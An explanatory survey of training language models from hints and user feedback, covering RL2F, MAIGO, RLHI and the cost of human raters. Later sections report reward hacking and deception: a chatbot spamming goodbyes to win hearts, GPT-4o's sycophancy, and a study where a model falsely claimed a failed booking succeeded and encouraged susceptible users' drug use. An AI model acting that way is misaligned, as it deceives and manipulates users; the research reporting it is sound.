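Each conversation gets a single reward, with no separate scores for individual messages. Cook and colleagues run eight conversations on each problem, with up to four attempts in each, and compare each conversation's reward with the group's average, as in GRPO. They also discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn. At the start of the conversation, success on the second attempt is worth 0.7 and on the fourth 0.34, so the student still gains by getting the answer right early.

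Hints let a student learn from problems that would otherwise be too hard. If a student working alone solves a problem only 1% of the time, every run fails in 92% of groups of eight, and the student learns nothing from those groups. If hints raise the chance of success to 30% within a run of up to four attempts, that share falls to 6%.

Klissarov and colleagues compare Gemini 2.5 Flash before and after RL2F training on a hard problem about a differential equation. Before training, the model gave the same wrong answer three times despite detailed hints, the last time without any visible reasoning. After training, it revised its assumptions twice and solved the problem. On a set of difficult applied maths problems, the trained Flash nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model of the same generation.

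Cook and colleagues trained a student model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on 2,000 olympiad problems with hints from a teacher model. Training conversations stopped after four attempts, but in tests the student kept improving for up to ten. Reinforcement learning on these conversations worked better than imitating successful ones. It also worked better than single-attempt training that used four times as many attempts per problem. Students trained by these two methods did equally well on the first attempt, but the one that had practised with hints did better as the conversation continued. Stronger teachers gave more useful hints during testing but made little difference during training, so developers don't need a stronger model to use this method.

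### Transfer to other subjects

If training teaches a student to use hints, the benefit should extend beyond the subject of the lessons. Cook and colleagues found that practice on maths problems helped the student use feedback on its programs, and that practice on programming helped with maths. Klissarov and colleagues tested Flash on three other subjects after training it only on maths, with a teacher giving hints in every case:

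| Test | Untrained | Single-attempt training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

RL2F raised the average by seven points, while single-attempt training had no effect. But two thirds of the gain came from the language puzzles.

The researchers also tested RL2F on ten tasks that take several turns but have no teacher, such as poker and finding a way through a maze. It raised the average score by about five points, though this gain was also uneven. Scores rose from 53% to 72% on sorting words into connected groups and from 75% to 87.5% on the maze, but fell from 21.3% to 18.7% on code editing. These results are good evidence that some of the skill transfers, but a developer couldn't assume that RL2F would help with a particular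 new task.

In a further experiment, the student learned to predict the teacher's messages as well as to respond to them. It could then act as its own teacher, criticising its attempts without seeing the solution. Klissarov and colleagues report that it did better this way than a student whose teacher had the solution.

### Teaching the student to ask

Students discovered only slowly in these lessons that asking a question could help. Cook and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage called *Q-priming*. They let the student converse with the teacher, and when its attempt on turn t was wrong, they replaced the attempt with a question with probability

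0.75ᵗ

The chance of a question is 75% on the first turn, 56% on the second and 32% on the fourth, so questions mostly come early. The software shows the model its failed attempt and the teacher's private information, then prompts it to write a question that would have been useful. The student learns to imitate the resulting conversations, in which it asks these questions without seeing the private information. Reinforcement learning follows as before.

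With Q-priming, the student kept asking questions throughout the later training and solved more problems. In tests where the user revealed a task bit by bit, it became more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question and made far fewer premature attempts to answer.

### When a hint gives the answer away

A student earns the same reward whether it uses a hint or copies an answer that the teacher revealed. Klissarov and colleagues searched the teachers' messages for the answer and also used a language model to look for leaks. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average. Cook and colleagues do not report a leak rate.

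Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues found in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) that at most 5% of teachers' messages contained leaks, which were more common when the teacher had the answer. The longest conversations, with ten attempts, can contain nine hints. If leaks were independent, a rate of 0.3% per message would affect about 3% of these conversations, and a rate of 5% would affect 37%.

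A teacher can also reveal nearly everything without stating the final answer. In one of Cupiał and colleagues' examples, the student had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross. The teacher, which hadn't seen the answer, told the student exactly how to rotate each copy, and the student then solved the puzzle. The help was useful, but the exchange tested whether the student could follow instructions more than whether it could work out its own mistake.

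### How much comes from trying again

A student that gets ten attempts will often succeed without any teaching. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Cupiał and colleagues measured this effect by having 13 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, act as both students and teachers. In one condition, the software only told the student to revise its solution. In another, the student received feedback from a copy of itself. The last column shows the results with whichever teacher worked best for each student:

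| Success within ten attempts | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths (Omni-MATH) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Programming contests | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Coloured-grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On the maths problems, students solved about 24% on the first attempt. Retrying without feedback added 21 percentage points, while retrying with the best teacher added 37. More than half of the apparent effect of teaching therefore came from extra attempts. On the other three tasks, extra attempts accounted for between 43% and 51% of it.

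The figures for the best teacher are slightly inflated, because the researchers identified that teacher after seeing the results, and some teachers will have ranked first by luck. But luck can't explain the whole difference, since the same model was the best maths teacher for ten of the 13 students. The average on maths across all pairs of student and teacher was 52.1%, eight points above retrying alone.

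Good teaching helped some of the weakest students most. Llama 8B solved 24.6% of the maths problems by retrying, 20.7% with its own feedback and 51.8% with the best teacher. An untrained model's criticism of its own work may therefore be worse than none, which gives context for the self-teaching result from RL2F.

The choice of student accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in improvement on every task, and the choice of teacher for at most about 13%. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the student's ability to use feedback. The figures don't quite establish this, because the measure of improvement includes gains from retrying. On maths, retrying alone explains much of the difference between two of the students. Qwen3.5-27B gained 50 points without feedback and 59 with its best teacher, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 14 and 15.

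The choice of teacher can still matter a great deal to an individual student. In maths, the gap between a student's best and worst teacher averaged 16 points. In 30% to 41% of comparisons, depending on the task, the model that solved fewer problems on its own was the more effective teacher.

In these main tests, unlike in RL2F, the teachers didn't have the answers. In a smaller test with four Gemma models, giving the teacher the answer raised success on language puzzles from 19.5% to 46.3%. It made much less difference in maths and almost none in programming, where the teacher could already see how the student's program had failed.

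Given these results, the students in RL2F and social meta-learning may have made better use of ten attempts with hints than untrained ones simply because they had learned to stop repeating themselves, which would help even if the hints were useless. Cook and colleagues have some evidence against this. After each hint, a student trained on successful conversations gave the correct answer a higher probability, while the untrained model showed no clear trend. A more direct test would replace the hints with a bare request to try again and measure how much of the trained student's advantage remains.

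### Losing track in long conversations

A longer conversation gives the teacher more chances to help, but it can also make the student perform worse. Lost-in-Conversation, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, presents the same task either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of task in *MAIGO*. Its average success rate fell from 79.3% with complete messages to 52.8% when the task came in pieces. On tasks that required calling software functions, the rate fell from 82.2% to 17.8%.

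One cause is the model's own earlier replies. It guesses at missing details, and the guesses then remain in the conversation as if they were established facts. To test this, the researchers replayed the conversations up to the last turn with the same user messages but deleted everything the model had previously written:

| Task | With its earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 16.8% | 54.5% |
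| School maths | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Programming | 74.4% | 79.9% |

The model improved on every task, though the programming result could be due to chance. The improvement is strong evidence for the cause, because nothing else in the conversations changed.

A chatbot can't always discard its own replies, since a user may refer back to them. The researchers' method, MAIGO, instead uses self-distillation to train the model to be less influenced by its earlier replies. The teacher is a copy of the model that receives only the user's messages, while the student also receives the replies. For the final answer, the teacher also receives the complete task in one piece.

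The copy is a less reliable guide when it strongly disagrees with what the student wrote, so the software reduces the weight of such replies. If d is the average disagreement over a reply and m is the median for the conversation so far, the weight is

m / (m + d)

A reply with typical disagreement gets a weight of one half, and one with three times as much gets a quarter.

MAIGO raised Qwen's success rate from 52.8% to 66.1% when the task came in pieces, and left it almost unchanged, at 78.6%, when the task came in one complete message. On tasks given in pieces, rewarding correct final answers with GRPO reached 55.2%, and RLSTA, a recent method that guides training with the model's behaviour on the complete message, reached 57.6%. MAIGO also worked on a smaller Qwen model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers didn't test larger models, which may lose track less often.

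Cook and colleagues' lessons also helped Gemma solve maths tasks given in pieces, even though every training problem was complete from the start. Its success rate on these tasks rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, still far below the 94.1% it achieved with complete messages.

When Cupiał and colleagues kept five rounds of attempts and hints in view instead of one, average success over the ten attempts rose by 9 points in maths and 12 in programming, so deleting earlier attempts would be a poor general rule for teaching. The earlier attempts may have helped because a teacher had commented on them, which made the student less likely to treat its old mistakes as correct. The teacher could also see which mistakes kept recurring.

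### Conversations with people

Crowdworkers did some of the teaching in two of the 2016 studies, but the recent methods rely on models that can usually see the answer. A person may give a vague hint, change their mind or lose patience. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested whether one part of the skill, asking good questions, carries over from simulated users to real ones.

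In one experiment, researchers removed some of the details from detailed descriptions of photographs and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description. With patient simulated users and one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made almost no difference when the model could not ask questions, so the improvement came from better questioning rather than better guessing.

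Then 76 people each tried to reproduce six photographs with an image generator. They wrote a request and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wished, up to 15. Each person used the trained assistant for half of their attempts and the untrained one for the other half.

| Average per attempt | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
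| Improvement in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

In tests with people, the trained assistant got better results from fewer questions, although the questions and answers were longer. The improvements in similarity were small, and training made less difference than it had with simulated users. The researchers tested only the version trained with patient simulated users, because training with impatient ones had brought no clear benefit in simulation.

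The participants were describing something they could see, so the study doesn't show how well people can teach a model to correct its mistakes. It also doesn't address what happens when the teacher is wrong. In RL2F, the teacher has the solution, so following its hints almost always helps. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether this could encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken. If a user wrongly insisted that 3(x − 2) is 3x − 2, a good student would keep its original answer. Training could include some confident but mistaken teachers and reward the student for resisting them.

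## Learning from users' ordinary conversations

Most people use a chatbot to get something they want, such as a letter or a working program, and when the first attempt is wrong, they say so and ask again. These unsolicited replies can guide the chatbot's training as a teacher's hints would, even though most users aren't trying to teach it. Researchers call this *implicit feedback*, and it accumulates for as long as people use the product.

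Developers can collect feedback from conversations in several ways. A language model can label each follow-up message as a complaint, a correction, praise or a new request. Users can also rate an answer directly with a thumb or a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also list whether the user continues the conversation and returns the next day. Abandoned chats are ambiguous, so a developer who counts the last answer in each one as a failure will penalise many good answers. Coding tools provide a clearer signal because developers can record which suggestions programmers accept.

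### What people write back

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT:

| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.51% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.77% |
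| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, but the category is broad. One user asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then wrote "give me 20 more make them creative", which criticises the first list. Another asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then how different social classes there would see it. This follow-up also counts as a retry with feedback, though the user may just have been curious.

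Human labellers can define feedback differently. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up messages (92%). In Jin and colleagues' figures, retries and praise make up only 45% of follow-ups. The hand-labelled conversations were longer than average, which explains part of the gap. Software also often fails to identify the messages that people label as feedback. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on hand-labelled conversations from two collections, it found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

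### What a learner gets from complaints

WildChat contains about 21 retries with feedback for every message of praise. A classifier that labels feedback as positive or negative could be right 95% of the time by always choosing negative. The most successful conversations may contain no feedback, since a satisfied user has no reason to write again. A model that learns only from whether feedback is positive or negative therefore gets many examples of answers to avoid and very few to repeat.

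Engineers could give each compliment more weight, as KTO allows, but training would then depend heavily on a few messages, and users sometimes praise bad responses. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because some users praised a model for answering a request it should have refused.

Complaints are more useful when training uses their content. A user who writes "I said 2000 + word" is telling the model that its essay was too short and how long it should have been.

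Researchers tried this before modern chatbots. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot that estimated how satisfied the other person was. When the estimate was high, the person's next reply became an example for the chatbot to imitate, which makes sense in small talk because both speakers have the same role. When it was low, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said, and was later trained to predict the answer. Both kinds of example improved its conversation, though the people talking to it were crowdworkers.

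Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 45,000 exchanges, after removing profanity and invalid messages. They calculated rewards from signs such as laughter and positive sentiment in people's replies. They trained new chatbots offline so that they could test each one before the public talked to it. One chatbot, trained with a reward for asking questions but without a KL penalty for drifting from ordinary language, asked only questions, including "where did you say to me?" Adding the penalty kept the language plausible, and 80 people rated the resulting chatbot above one trained with an existing offline method.

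### Rewriting the failed answer

Jin and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning from human interaction* (RLHI), turns a complaint into a preference comparison:

1. A language model finds a message that retries a request and gives feedback.
2. The model in training rewrites its earlier answer to take account of the message. Its instructions tell it to follow safety guidelines even if the user wants otherwise.
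3. A reward model scores both versions, and the software discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower. Further filters remove pairs that probably came from unclear requests.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, given only the conversation up to that point and a short summary of the user's preferences.

The summary, or *persona*, is drawn from the user's other conversations and might note that they like statistics or short answers. A second version of RLHI uses the persona to learn from requests that received no feedback. The model generates 64 answers to each request, a reward model scores them based on the persona, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best answer over the worst.

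The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and compared its answers with ChatGPT's original answers. OpenAI's o3 model judged which answer each user would prefer. The researchers also tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single requests with no information about the user.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
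| New answers written without the user's reply | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| RLHI: rewrites using the user's reply | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Best and worst of several answers, no persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| RLHI: best and worst of 64 answers, with persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on new answers without using the users' replies. On the first test, this added 13.8 points, and using the replies added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval, using the replies added only half a point. In a small study, ten people preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but this doesn't show how much the replies contributed.

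Filtering made a much larger difference. Training on unfiltered rewrites gained 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on standard benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with filtering. Much of the gain therefore depends on the reward model in step 3 and its automatic estimate of what users asked for, so the method learns from users less directly than it seems to.

The data may also have needed unusually heavy filtering. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. For example, a complaint that ChatGPT's essay was too short might not make sense as a reply to Llama's.

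### Comparing each word with and without the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't need a rewrite or a reward model. They use SDPO, the self-distillation method that others have applied to error messages, with the user's next message as the teacher's extra information. Each token of the model's old answer gets the advantage

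A = ln( probability with the user's next message / probability without it )

The advantage is negative for any token that the user's message makes less likely.

In one example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the probabilities are:

| Token | Without the objection | With the objection | Advantage |
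|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 60% | 75% | +0.22 |
| , | 50% | 2% | −3.22 |
| water | 90% | 80% | −0.12 |

The penalty falls mainly on the comma after "YES", where the model continued instead of stopping. The word "water" is penalized less because it is still likely to follow the comma, even when the model is given the objection. Training on this exchange makes the model more likely to stop after "YES", without the user having to point out the comma or write a better answer.

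The formula also handles irrelevant replies. If a user gets a draft email and then asks "What is 27*4?", the question hardly changes the probability of any word in the email. The advantages are close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training:

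| Model | Chat requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
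| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small, and the model with the largest gain also got worse at maths and coding. But copying the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote, can't explain the improvement. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

Selecting conversations mattered less than it did for RLHI. With 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, but lost 0.6 on maths and coding.

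The same method can adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat the version without this training in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preferences.

### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to requests that had led to complaints, either from the request alone or with the user's complaint in view. They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of these answers. The results for WildChat data were:

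| Test and model | Answers from the request alone | Answers using the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench, Mistral | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints in training raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. Vicuna's WildBench score even fell below the 26.0 it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a complaint often reveals something the user had left out of the request. A model that learns to guess at unstated wishes may follow a complete, precise request less closely.

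In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that automatic judges miss the benefit of user feedback. They took 500 difficult requests with good answers and planted four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect, to make 2,000 faulty answers. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with and without feedback explaining the fault. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

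| Faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the fault. On real complaints, a stronger Gemini model chose the corrected answer 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both versions, and 54% when Qwen had. Ties counted as failures to choose it. Judges were worse at recognising a correction when a similar model had missed the fault on its own. For the same reason, RLHI's filter may throw away corrections that only a user could have prompted.

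The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, but the evidence from real complaints is much weaker. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with a human checker had a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The test also favoured the version written with access to the complaint, because success meant dealing with that complaint. The researchers didn't train a model on the revisions.

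The studies conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues also found that users' replies added almost nothing on a standard benchmark and helped most clearly when the judge knew the user's preferences. Many complaints reflect personal preferences. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the answer should change for that person but not for everyone who wants pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' classifier labelled only 47.9% of real complaints as ones that should change the answer for all users.

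The training methods also differed. Liu and colleagues' models imitated every new answer, while RLHI filtered its pairs and also learned from the rejected versions. Jin and colleagues found that imitation alone worked less well. An experiment to settle the question would train two copies of one model on the same conversations, one with the users' replies and one without, filter both sets in the same way, and keep personal requests separate from real errors. People who knew what the original users wanted would then judge both models' answers to new requests.

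### When users reward the wrong thing

Users' approval can be a poor training target even when it is recorded perfectly. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would get a heart from the user, as about one in 1,000 does. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts, but the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

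The researchers then trained versions of the chatbot that gave hearts different weights alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and to users who hadn't finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

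A better-known failure happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the model became strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th and began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

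Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives an honest answer 2 points more than a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings give the flattering answer 5 points more. If the thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still scores 0.5 points higher overall. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI didn't show that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Paid raters can reward agreeable answers too, so using them instead of users wouldn't necessarily have prevented the problem.

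The warning signs before release were also weak. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and users in a live trial seemed to like the update. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and product use, so it was likely to miss a model that had become too good at winning approval.

### Learning whom to manipulate

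In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs down if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

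The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else sound advice. Among 1,000 users, encouraging everyone would please the 20 susceptible users and displease the other 980, while encouraging only the 20 would please all 1,000. A large majority of sensible users therefore offers little protection if the model can tell which users are susceptible, as it could here from clues in each user's description.

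Common safeguards worked only partly. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

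All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how many real users would respond this way.

### Whose conversations count

Paid raters know that their judgements will train a model, but a user correcting a condolence letter may be thinking only of the letter. The correction may name the person who died and describe the illness. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such conversations can leak private information. Deleting a conversation from the logs after training doesn't undo its effect on the model's weights. RLHI's personas add another risk because each is a profile of one person drawn from many conversations.

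WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that any company training on conversations needs transparency, consent and rules for using the data. They also warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and their method can't distinguish such attempts from honest corrections.

The people who supply useful feedback are also unrepresentative of users as a whole. Jin and colleagues removed non-English prompts, users with fewer than three conversations or more than 100, and users whose feedback a language model didn't classify as meaningful. This made the data cleaner but excluded newcomers and people who say little when an answer disappoints them. Kleine Buening and colleagues' selected dataset had about 20,000 conversations, but 6,000 were unusable because the user never wrote back.

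Variety among users seems to help the model as well as the people represented in the data. Jin and colleagues trained one model on data from 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from ten users, and the first model was better. Developers could therefore benefit from seeking out the users their filters now remove, for instance by collecting conversations in more languages or occasionally asking quiet users whether an answer helped.

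## What human feedback costs and how to need less of it

Users correct chatbots for free, but developers can't choose what users comment on, and few users could check a legal argument. Developers who need particular judgements usually buy them through companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the raters. Besides wages, collecting feedback involves delays, wasted data and strain on the raters.

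### What raters earn and buyers pay

Pay depends heavily on expertise. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

General work pays much less. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes a project that Mercor ran for Meta. The project employed about 5,000 labellers at its peak and paid a base rate of $21 an hour. Mercor ended it in late 2025 and offered workers places on a very similar project starting at $16 an hour.

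Pay for the same kind of work can also vary widely between companies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares rates advertised in December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. Advertised rates overstate what people earn if they spend much of their time waiting for tasks.

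Some buyers pay per item. One annotation from a specialist could cost as much as $100 in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a real user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a full record of complex work across several tools.

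AI companies spend large sums with data-labelling firms. Google spent about $150 million with Scale AI in 2024 and planned to spend $200 million in 2025, but decided to leave after Meta bought 49% of Scale. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to financial documents described in Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US labelling firms. These sums also pay for demonstrations, test questions and simulated workplaces, so they don't measure spending on judgements alone.

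The buyer pays more than the rater earns. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At that ratio, an hour that pays the rater $30 costs the buyer $45.

### How long a judgement takes

The time people need varies even more than their pay. In the table below, the times for clips come from Christiano and colleagues' experiments, and the times for written answers come from Wu and colleagues'. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza, describes tasks in which people spent several hours writing a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of grading criteria.

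| Task | Time | Wages at $30 an hour | Wages at $170 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two short clips | 4 seconds | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Compare four answers | 6 minutes | $3.00 | $17.00 |
| Write a model answer | 15 minutes | $7.50 | $42.50 |
| Write a question, ideal answer and criteria | 3 hours | $90.00 | $510.00 |

An average also hides irregular delays. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that people may take anywhere from seconds to minutes to answer the same kind of question. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, a single labeller who didn't follow the usual schedule disrupted the training. Simulated raters always answer at once, so experiments with them don't reveal this problem.

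### A six-week contract

Lambert describes how a team might buy preference comparisons under a small contract of about $500,000. The team first agrees on detailed instructions with the vendor. It has to book raters weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding. The data then arrives in weekly batches for six weeks.

The first batches mostly help correct misunderstandings, and the team will probably throw much of this data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should be visibly improving the model. An inexperienced team may not have reached that point, but it must still keep collecting comparisons under its contract, using outputs from models it doesn't trust. If its training software isn't ready, the data will be out of date before anyone can use it.

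Discarding data raises the cost of each comparison that is kept. Suppose a team pays $45 per hour of each rater's time, and three raters each spend five minutes on every comparison. Each comparison then costs $11.25, and $500,000 buys about 44,000 of them. If the team discards the first two of six equal batches, it keeps about 30,000 comparisons, which effectively cost $16.88 each.

Lambert reports that some data vendors delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. The Chinese article on the data trade describes a worse case, in which an order worth 5 million yuan passed through layers of subcontractors and the workers received only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was filler. Buyers have responded by training a model with and without each supplier's data, and permanently dropping suppliers whose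 data doesn't help.

Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on human data that never contributed to a final model. Some of this spending is a normal part of learning what data to ask for.

### Strain on the people who judge

Short contracts and fast deadlines suit buyers, but they shift much of the risk to workers. In Dzieza's investigation, a writer using the name Katya took a Mercor job after AI had automated much of her work in content marketing. The project paused two days after she started, and Mercor then cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening. The induction meeting was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

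*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a union, lists similar complaints from US workers, including unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, many of whom have few better options.

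Companies also monitor raters. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about screen monitoring and biometric identity checks on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses these practices and that workers agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November.

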